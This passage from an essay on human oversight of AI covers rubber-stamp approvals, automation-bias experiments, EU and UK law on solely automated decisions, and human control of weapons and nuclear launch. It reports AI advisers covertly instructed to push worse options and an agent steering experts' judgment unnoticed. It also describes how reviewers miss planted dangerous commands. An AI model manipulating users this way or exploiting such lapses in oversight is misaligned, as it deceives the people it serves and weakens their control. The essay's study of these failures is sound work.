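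An agency that receives 10,000 claims a day would need 417 officials to give each claim 20 minutes of human attention. With five officials, it could give that much attention to 120 claims, or 1.2%, if they approved the rest unread. That might be a better use of their time than spending 14 seconds on every claim, but most of the approvals would then be rubber stamps by design. The same arithmetic applies to officers who approve military targets, and courts have had to decide when human review is too cursory to count.

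Aghion and Tirole list overload among the causes of lost control, because a principal with too many decisions reluctantly approves many bad proposals. In the first column of the table, suppose that having ten times as many claims makes each one ten times as hard to check. E falls from 0.60 to 0.06, and the AI's real authority rises from 0.20 to 0.47, although the software has not improved. Urgency has a similar effect. Company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives usually have to accept it, and outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is finished usually have to accept it too.

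AI agents make this problem larger because each approval may cover more work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that this has been doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. A ten-minute review takes a sixth of the time a person would need to do a one-hour task, but about 1/160 of the time they would need for a 27-hour task.

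The time horizon measures what models can do, not how often people check on them, and a user can still ask for a report every hour. But the main benefit of handing over a long task is not having to check on it. Frequent checks also help only if the person can follow what has happened so far, and that ability may fade. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is now doing the work they would have practised on. In the model's terms, an official who last decided a claim from scratch three years ago would need more effort for each unit of checking than she used to.

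### From radiologists to AI agents

The official in the model checks exactly as much as is worthwhile for her. Real people may defer to a machine more than she does. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, since long before language models. This bias can lead people to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or to follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

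Skill does not reliably protect people from over-reliance. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at spotting difficult cancers when they used the tool. The site also describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The false prices influenced experienced estate agents as strongly as they influenced undergraduates, but the agents largely denied it, unlike the students, who admitted it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) linked over-reliance in recruitment to AI that performs impressively.

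The newer experiments use AI that can give reasons for its recommendations. For *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 real entries to a health equity competition were good enough to go to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

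Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as non-experts. On factual criteria, the rationale made no significant difference.

A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), measures the quality of 3,002 screening decisions. Both groups with AI help did better than the people who worked alone, so some deference was useful. But adding rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's recommendations without making their decisions any better than the recommendations alone did. There was also some evidence that the rationales led people to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. A rule that AI must give reasons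 for its recommendations, as it does in arrangement C at the benefits agency, could therefore weaken the judgment of the official it was meant to help.

More encouragingly, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's factual reasons for failing an entry were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they had a written rationale. But the clicking may not have caused the overruling, since people who already disagreed had more reason to look.

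### Decisions made by coin toss

These results don't show who really decided, because an evaluator who follows good advice might have reached the same conclusion alone. An experiment can settle this by choosing the advice at random. In an October 2026 trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend expanding or ending it. Each specialist worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code.

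The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible answers each. One was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs. A coin toss, which the participants didn't know about, determined which answer the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for its side.

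On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The share choosing a given side differed by 72 percentage points between the two coin results, so roughly 72% of these choices would have gone the other way if the coin had. This is close to a direct measurement of rubber-stamping as defined here. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

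The coin toss for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. People made the final decision, but by then the AI had largely settled it through choices about measurement and method, which a rule protecting only the last step would not cover.

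More than half of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the AI agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Outsiders therefore can't rely on an official's sincere account alone to know who decided.

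The trial was small, the work had no consequences for a real cooperative, and Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These weaknesses can't easily explain an effect as large as 72 points. However, both answers were defensible, so participants who followed the agent were not making a mistake and had little to lose.

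### Wrong advice, confidently accepted

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied deference that does lead to mistakes by choosing questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer.

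In one experiment, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. When the researchers displayed the AI's advice automatically, as much office software does, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

Participants who gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one consulted the AI less and answered more accurately. When the researchers reminded them of the stakes before every question, those with AI access declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people with the same stakes and no AI.

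The researchers built these questions to defeat the AI, so we can't infer from the results how often people are misled in ordinary use. A disability claim also matters more than a film trivia question. But benefits officials also need a way to say "I don't know", such as asking a doctor for another letter or sending the claim to a colleague. They will do this less often if a fluent draft makes every case look ready to decide.

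Officials may also overestimate how well the AI's aims match their own. The principal in Aghion and Tirole's model knows the degree of match, α, but a real one has to judge it from experience. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Two of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and one of these also used established influence tactics. Both raised the odds that people would prefer the worse option, by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of participants called the adviser with only the hidden instruction helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the one that also used influence tactics.

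In the model, such a misjudgement could lead the official to approve many more recommendations that she would reject if she were informed. Suppose e is 0.95 and she believes α is also 0.95, when it is really 0.6. If informed, she would reject 400 of 1,000 recommendations, but she checks so little that she approves about 361 of those 400. Had she known the true α, she would have checked over four times as much and approved 228 of them.

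To check an AI's recommendation, an official also needs information that didn't come from the AI. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports MIT research which found that working with AI can worsen decisions when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion. An official who compares an AI's recommendation with the same AI's summary of the file will nearly always find that the two agree.

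### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Data from everyday use are rarer than experimental data, but coding agents produce a lot of them. An agent like Claude Code can ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic published the figure while promoting an automated check that replaces most of the requests, so it had an interest in making human approval look weak.

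Users who approve 97% of commands may still be reading them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, more than the real users do. The override rate (the share of recommendations that the human rejects or changes) depends on the quality of the advice as well as the reviewer's attention.

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands separates the two. It recruited 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so users at their own computers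 may well be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits the workload argument, since each request took only a moment to read but there were dozens of them.

Many users have stopped approving commands one by one. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. These users crossed a visible line when they changed a setting. An official who must approve each refusal has no such setting to change, and can save effort only by reading less of each case.

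When Claude presents a plan for the whole task, though, the same users reject it 39% of the time. Users have their own views on what they want built, whereas approving a particular command mostly means confirming a technical detail. Anthropic's economic research describes a similar division of labour, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how.

An agency could learn from this and ask its officials fewer but more important questions. But the farming trial shows the risk of leaving the "how" to the AI. Seemingly technical choices, such as whether to measure yield per hectare or relative to costs, largely determined whether analysts recommended keeping the programme.

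### When deferring makes sense

A patient who follows her doctor's advice without checking it against medical journals has not given up control of her life in a worrying way. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that deferring to a better adviser is usually sensible, which is why they had to find questions their AI got wrong.

The table of the two offices supports this reply. With the stronger AI, the official catches 10% of the recommendations she would object to, down from 60%. But the AI makes so many fewer of them that she lets through only 45 per 1,000 recommendations, instead of 80. Her expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.91. If she checked as much as before, she would catch more errors, but the extra effort would leave her worse off overall.

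There is evidence for such gains outside the model. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the farming trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The analysts who let a coin toss settle their judgement calls also produced much sounder work. A claimant who cares mainly about a correct decision might accept that trade.

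Competence at one part of a job can hide weakness in another, though. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they used an AI agent to complete a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to break the task into parts and examine the agent's output. A study of 20 people can at most suggest that deferring sensibly to an adviser requires knowing where it is weak.

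A low override rate can therefore mean good advice, inattentive officials or both. The override rate in the two offices falls from 12% to 0.5%. If the official had kept checking as much as before, better advice would have reduced it to 3%. The rest of the fall is due to her checking less. An outsider who sees only the 0.5% rate cannot make this calculation.

The right to say no can also matter when nobody uses it. A civil servant who knows the minister hates a policy won't propose it, so the minister influences proposals she never sees. Aghion and Tirole describe another way an uninformed principal can use her veto. If the agent can show her evidence she can verify at once, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the worst option. An official who can't tell whether a claimant qualifies could still refuse to sign a rejection unless the draft includes the medical letter and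 proof that the claimant had a chance to reply. This takes little time and preserves some real authority, though only over errors that such evidence can reveal.

The minister's kind of influence is harder to reproduce with AI. The civil servant anticipates her reaction because he has a career to protect. Software will reflect officials' objections only if someone builds them in, for example by training the next version on the drafts that officials rejected. If the officials have approved nearly everything for a year, those records will contain little about what they would have refused, and the next version will be trained as if almost all of its predecessor's drafts were right.

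## The legal line at "solely automated" decisions

European data protection law has drawn a line at human involvement since 1978, so its history is a long test of whether "a human decides" can work as a rule. Regulators and courts have greatly changed what its key word, "solely", requires, even though the wording has barely changed.

### From France to the GDPR

France's data protection law of January 1978 restricted the use of automated profiles in decisions that involved assessing someone's behaviour. A court could not use a profile of the person as the basis ("pour fondement") for such a decision at all. An administrative or private body, such as a benefits office or a bank, could use one, but not as the sole basis ("pour seul fondement").

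In 1995 the European Union adopted the weaker version for everyone. Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive gave people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate them, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. In 1992 the European Commission had worried that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Software could assist, the Commission wrote, but "human judgment must have its place". The drafters had therefore foreseen that people might rubber-stamp a computer's output, but the word "solely" doesn't rule that out.

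Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, keeps the phrase. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards.

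Article 22 has such wide exceptions that it is closer to an ordinary regulation than to a taboo, but somebody still has to decide which cases fall under it.

### One official is enough

If the law restricts only decisions that a machine makes alone, an organisation can avoid the restriction by adding one person to the process. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls the word "solely" a long-standing concern.

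Germany's Federal Court of Justice read "solely" literally in a January 2014 case about credit scores. It held that a lender made an automated decision only if it relied on the score alone, without examining the case further. If a person still had to make the final decision, the rule did not apply.

From 2014, Poland's public job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Officials could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The low override rate doesn't show whether the officials were still deciding, but under a literal reading of "solely", the decisions weren't solely automated in either case, because an official could change them.

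At the hypothetical benefits agency, the literal rule does not cover arrangement C, because an official writes each decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. It does not cover D either, because an official approves each draft. It does cover E for every claim that no official opens, since the decision takes effect without anyone acting. It would be a stretch for the agency to argue that an official who had a day to object, but never saw the file, chose not to object.

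The literal line therefore falls between D and E, and it is easy to cross. An agency with 10,000 claims a day could move from E to D by hiring one official to spend eight hours a day approving drafts, at just under three seconds each.

### More than a token gesture

EU regulators tried to close this gap before the GDPR took effect. Their joint body, the Article 29 Working Party, issued guidelines in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Under the guidelines, organisations could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer had to consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. If someone routinely applied the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision was still solely automated.

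An outsider could check a reviewer's authority and competence from her job description and training record, but would find it much harder to check whether she considered all the data in a particular case.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sets a more demanding test. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which does not offer a legal interpretation, calls human oversight meaningful if it is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Nobody can apply this definition to a single approval. An official who reads every file carefully but always agrees with the software may not have improved anything. The EDPS also suggests a more practical presumption: if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously.

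On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the standard in three rulings on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

In the first case, Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected signs of fraud. Uber said that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated, and that it closed an account only when two of them agreed. In 2021 a lower court accepted this as genuine human involvement. The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. As far as the court could tell, the human role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and the drivers were entitled to an explanation of the logic behind the decisions.

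The second case concerned how Uber's software matched drivers with passengers and set fares. The parties mainly disputed whether these decisions significantly affected drivers, and the court held that they did because drivers' incomes depended on them. In the third case, the court ordered Ola to explain its use of "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles. Both companies had invoked trade secrets, but the court did not accept that this justified withholding everything. In October 2023, a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the information it owed them.

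The first ruling matters most for the line because the court expected Uber to show that its employees had really decided. The drivers couldn't have shown what happened inside Uber's office, and they didn't need to. When the evidence was missing, the court treated the decision as automated. A newspaper reader who sees no evidence either way has no such default and no power to demand the records.

But two courts heard much the same account of Uber's procedure and reached opposite conclusions, although the literal reading would have left them little to disagree about.

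### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders scores for how likely consumers are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

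SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection regulator in the state of Hesse, which rejected the complaint. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

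The CJEU reasoned as follows.

1. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, when automated processing is its only basis, and when it has legal or similarly significant effects.
2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the concept is broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability.
3. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, which nobody disputed.
4. The effect on OQ was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, too low a score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.
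5. If the score were only a preparation for the bank's decision, people would lose their protection. SCHUFA would owe them no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, and unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is in principle a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never objects. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring.

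The CJEU treated an earlier stage, where no human was present, as the decision, which made the bank clerk's involvement largely irrelevant. It did this without changing the meaning of "solely". This approach works well for cases like the farming trial, in which the AI had settled most of the outcome before a person made the final recommendation.

But "strongly" is a matter of degree, and the judgment sets no threshold and gives no test for telling reliance on a score from agreement with it. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to a bank, and the bank refuses 950. If its clerks would have refused 900 of them after reading the applications without the score, the score changed far fewer outcomes than the refusal rate suggests. The CJEU didn't have to settle this because it took the Wiesbaden court's description as given (Verfassungsblog 2023), but the next court may have to hear evidence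 on it. The test is also a practical problem for SCHUFA, because whether its calculation is a "decision" depends on how its customers use the score.

On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on what it meant for AI. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports the commissioner's view that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, as they do credit scores. If courts accept the comparison, the ruling covers much ordinary decision support. The table applies the different readings to the benefits agency. The last column is the least certain because the CJEU stressed that its case involved three parties, whereas the agency runs its own software.

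| Arrangement | "Solely" read literally | The human's role must be meaningful | SCHUFA's reasoning, if it extends to a single agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: AI recommends, official writes the decision | Outside the rule | Outside, if the official considers the case | Inside, if officials draw strongly on the recommendation |
| D: official approves the AI's draft | Outside the rule | Depends on what the official does before approving | Inside, if officials draw strongly on the draft |
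| E: takes effect unless an official objects | Inside, if nobody opens the file | Inside, unless an official really reviews the file | Inside |

A decision covered by the rule isn't necessarily unlawful. A benefits agency could ask the legislature to authorise it with suitable safeguards. But the agency would then have to defend automation openly instead of relying on the fact that an official was present.

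People affected by such decisions have also gained a better right to information. In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. To use this right, though, a person first has to suspect that software was involved.

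### Britain defines the word

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

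This puts the regulators' guidance into the statute. An official who approves 10,000 drafts a day would almost certainly fail the test, and the agency could no longer argue that the wording supported its position.

The Act widened the category of automated decisions, but it also relaxed the rules for most of them. Before, an organisation needed one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision. Now it can generally do so if it tells people about the decision, lets them respond, and gives them a way to contest the result and get human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, so a disability claim would still have strong protection, while many loan applications would not.

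The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. They could, for example, say that a review lasting less than a minute does not count. That would turn part of the standard back into a rule, which agencies could satisfy with reviews lasting just over a minute.

### What Brussels is changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and the proposal would reword it to say that organisations may make such decisions if one of the exceptions applies. The contract exception would also cover decisions that a human could have made just as well. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objected in a position paper that the changes moved away from a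 prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026).

As written, the two versions permit nearly the same things. But a taboo depends partly on which side has to justify itself, and "may, only where" is a weaker basis for a taboo than "shall have the right not to".

Many national governments seem to have agreed with the campaigners about the form of the rule. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council, where those governments negotiate, restored "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", in the words of its explanatory note (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). It kept the Commission's point that automation could be necessary for a contract even where a human could also decide. In a revised draft of 21 May (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026), Article 22 again opens with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision.

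The governments settled their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament should agree its own position in February. Negotiations between the governments and Parliament can start only then, so the 2018 wording still applies in December 2026. Neither the Commission's version of Article 22 nor the one in the Council's May draft defines "solely" or mentions meaningful involvement. Unless the negotiators add a definition, regulators and courts will still have to work out what "solely" means.

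The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems regardless of who makes the decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess who qualifies for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply to C, D and E alike, so an agency can't avoid them by adding a nominal human.

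Article 14 is mostly about what people are able to do. An inspector can check that the software has an override button and that staff know how to use it, but an office where nobody ever presses it may still satisfy the design requirement. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that the Act assumes the people it puts in charge have almost superhuman abilities, and that oversight may become an empty formality. They also don't think keeping a human is always right. Lawmakers may trust people because their flaws are familiar, and overlook improvements that well-designed automation could bring.

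For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two people to separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The number of reviewers is easy to count, and a second reviewer helps if the two work independently. But Uber told the Dutch courts that two employees had agreed, and that didn't satisfy the appeal court.

Article 14 has no enforcement record yet. Its duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendments in late June, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the new deadlines have been in force since July. A July 2026 article in The National Law Review gives them as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers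 systems such as those that assess benefit claims, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products.

### Whether courts can hold the line

Over nearly five decades, the legal test has moved from whether a person took part towards whether that person made a difference. The newer test is closer to what a claimant wants from a human decision, but it is harder to check. It is partly fair to blame evasion for this shift. Uber presented a two-person review that the appeal court found inadequate, and the German ruling of 2014 showed lenders how to stay outside the rule. But the drafters of 1995 also wanted to permit decision support, so some organisations that kept a human in the process were using the law as its drafters intended.

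Courts and regulators can apply a standard that scattered witnesses could not, because they can act without others joining them. Courts can demand training records, take testimony and decide which side loses if evidence is missing. The public can then rely on the verdict, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

The main weakness is that courts rule rarely and slowly. Member states had to implement the 1995 directive by October 1998, yet the CJEU did not rule on the scope of the line until 25 years later. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for a judgment that sent her case back to the court in Wiesbaden. By then, SCHUFA said, it had erased the score she was challenging. The Amsterdam drivers had the backing of a union and a campaign group, but most people who are refused a loan or a benefit have no such support.

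Each ruling also depends heavily on its facts. The Uber judgment is a useful guide to cases where a company can't describe its reviewers' qualifications, but much less useful for an agency whose well-qualified officials spend 40 seconds on a case. A long series of judgments could make the standard specific enough to work almost like a rule, but at the present rate AI systems will have changed many times before that happens.

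Some critics don't want regulators to have this role. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that the Council's approach to the package gives more interpretive power to the same regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary. The complaint is about data protection law in general, not Article 22, but it shows that interpreters can sustain a standard only while the people bound by it accept their readings or fail to persuade a legislature to overturn them. In Britain, the legislature has already adopted the regulators' definition and loosened the prohibition in the same Act.

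Courts could probably enforce "meaningful human involvement" as law, at least against organisations that somebody has the means to sue. Their rulings alone are much less likely to sustain it as a taboo, since most people would learn of a violation years later, if at all. The burden of proof may be the most useful thing the Dutch case adds, because it gives every organisation a reason to document its reviews before anyone complains. Some organisations would respond by reviewing cases properly, while others would just write better records of the same three-second approvals.

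## Human control over weapons and nuclear launch

Governments have considered two lines for keeping military decisions in human hands. The narrow one reserves for humans the decision whether to use nuclear weapons. The broad one requires humans to control every use of force, down to a single drone strike. Several nuclear powers have accepted the narrow line in statements of a sentence or two. Diplomats have discussed the broad one in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a binding rule.

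### Who orders a nuclear strike

In October 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Two years later the Biden administration turned this promise into an instruction to federal agencies not to use AI to remove the human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use (quoted in DiNapoli 2026, *The End of the Loop*).

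Britain's defence ministry wrote in June 2022 that, regardless of any AI in its strategic systems, it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. France joined Britain and the United States in a similar statement that summer. According to the White House, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024.

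| Commitment | What has to stay human | Does it reach early warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 and 2024 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Yes, where they are critical, but only by requiring a human to be involved |
| Britain, 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Not expressly |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use the weapons | Not expressly |

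None of these is a treaty, and none gives anyone a right to inspect. Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting, and a later president can replace the 2024 instruction without asking Congress. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, still treats it as current policy, but *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Donald Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Congress made a somewhat firmer commitment in December 2024, when it set a US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That policy covers how the decision is carried out, but not the information the president bases it on.

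Russia took part in none of these statements. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to allow retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version but rejected it and left the last step to officers in a bunker, even though no public norm required a human there.

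That is a reason not to infer too much from the agreement on the narrow line. Leaders rarely want to give up the most important power they have, so it is easy for them to promise to keep it. Scientists also found the 14-day limit on embryo research easy to obey while no embryo could survive that long in a laboratory. The agreement will be harder to keep if a government decides that its leaders can't respond fast enough to an attack.

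A violation would also be hard to detect. Outsiders could tell from an explosion that the weapon was nuclear, but not whether a human or an AI chose to use it. They would have to rely on the word of the government that launched it.

### Before the order

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed far too few for a real attack. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the satellites had detected and whether to believe the warning.

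The three commitments treat Petrov's job differently. Replacing him with software wouldn't break the Biden–Xi statement, as long as a leader still gave the order to launch. The US wording would probably require keeping him, because few if any actions are more critical to informing a president than judging whether an attack is real. But it doesn't require him to have any information beyond what the software gives him, or enough time to doubt it.

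An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and by common estimates a president has ten minutes or less to decide. A president who learns that software puts the probability of an attack at 98% can't check the radar data in that time. As in the farming trial, the software could largely determine the outcome beforehand, in this case by discarding certain signals.

Some commanders have wanted to reduce the human role in parts of this work. DiNapoli quotes the head of NORAD, the command that warns the United States and Canada of missile attack, who told a Senate hearing in February 2020 that some of its systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The systems would then act without waiting for a person, who would watch and could step in. He added that people should keep the decisions that ethically and morally had to be theirs.

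The three commitments cover advice to leaders even less clearly. A president who asked a language model how Russia would react to a limited strike would still be the human in the loop. All three would allow leaders to take advice even from the models that used nuclear weapons in nearly every simulated crisis.

One argument for leaving this open is that better software might recognise a false alarm that tired officers would miss, and a ban on AI in early warning would give up that benefit. A narrower rule could keep most of the benefit by requiring at least one person to assess the warning from a source the AI has not processed. The existing commitments don't include this requirement.

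### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

For other weapons, campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group later explained that the technology should be predictable, the user should understand the target area and the likely effects, somebody should be able to intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable.

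The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander who decides to release a weapon into an area, knowing what it will attack there, may have exercised enough judgment without seeing any particular target.

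The two standards therefore differ in when a human is involved. "Control" suggests that someone can still affect the weapon after launch, while "judgment" can be complete before it. Both standards also depend largely on an adjective that has no agreed meaning.

It is unclear how much of the Pentagon's version is still in force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 AI memo "apparently removed" the requirement. But a strategy memo does not necessarily amend a directive, and in July Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the department's definition of an autonomous weapon as current. That definition covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

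*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) followed in July, reporting that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval does not make them law.

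DiNapoli would drop the language of loops, because whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop depends on which tasks the loop includes. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering, but only on it if it covers just speed and distance. The same problem arises with the Air Force's planned uncrewed "wingmen", whose missions a pilot in another aircraft would direct like plays in a football game. DiNapoli also objects that a human can be in the loop without their involvement meeting any minimum standard of quality. He prefers meaningful human control as the standard for targeting, and argues that the Pentagon already applies something like it, though in a disjointed form.

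### A definition, and then no negotiations

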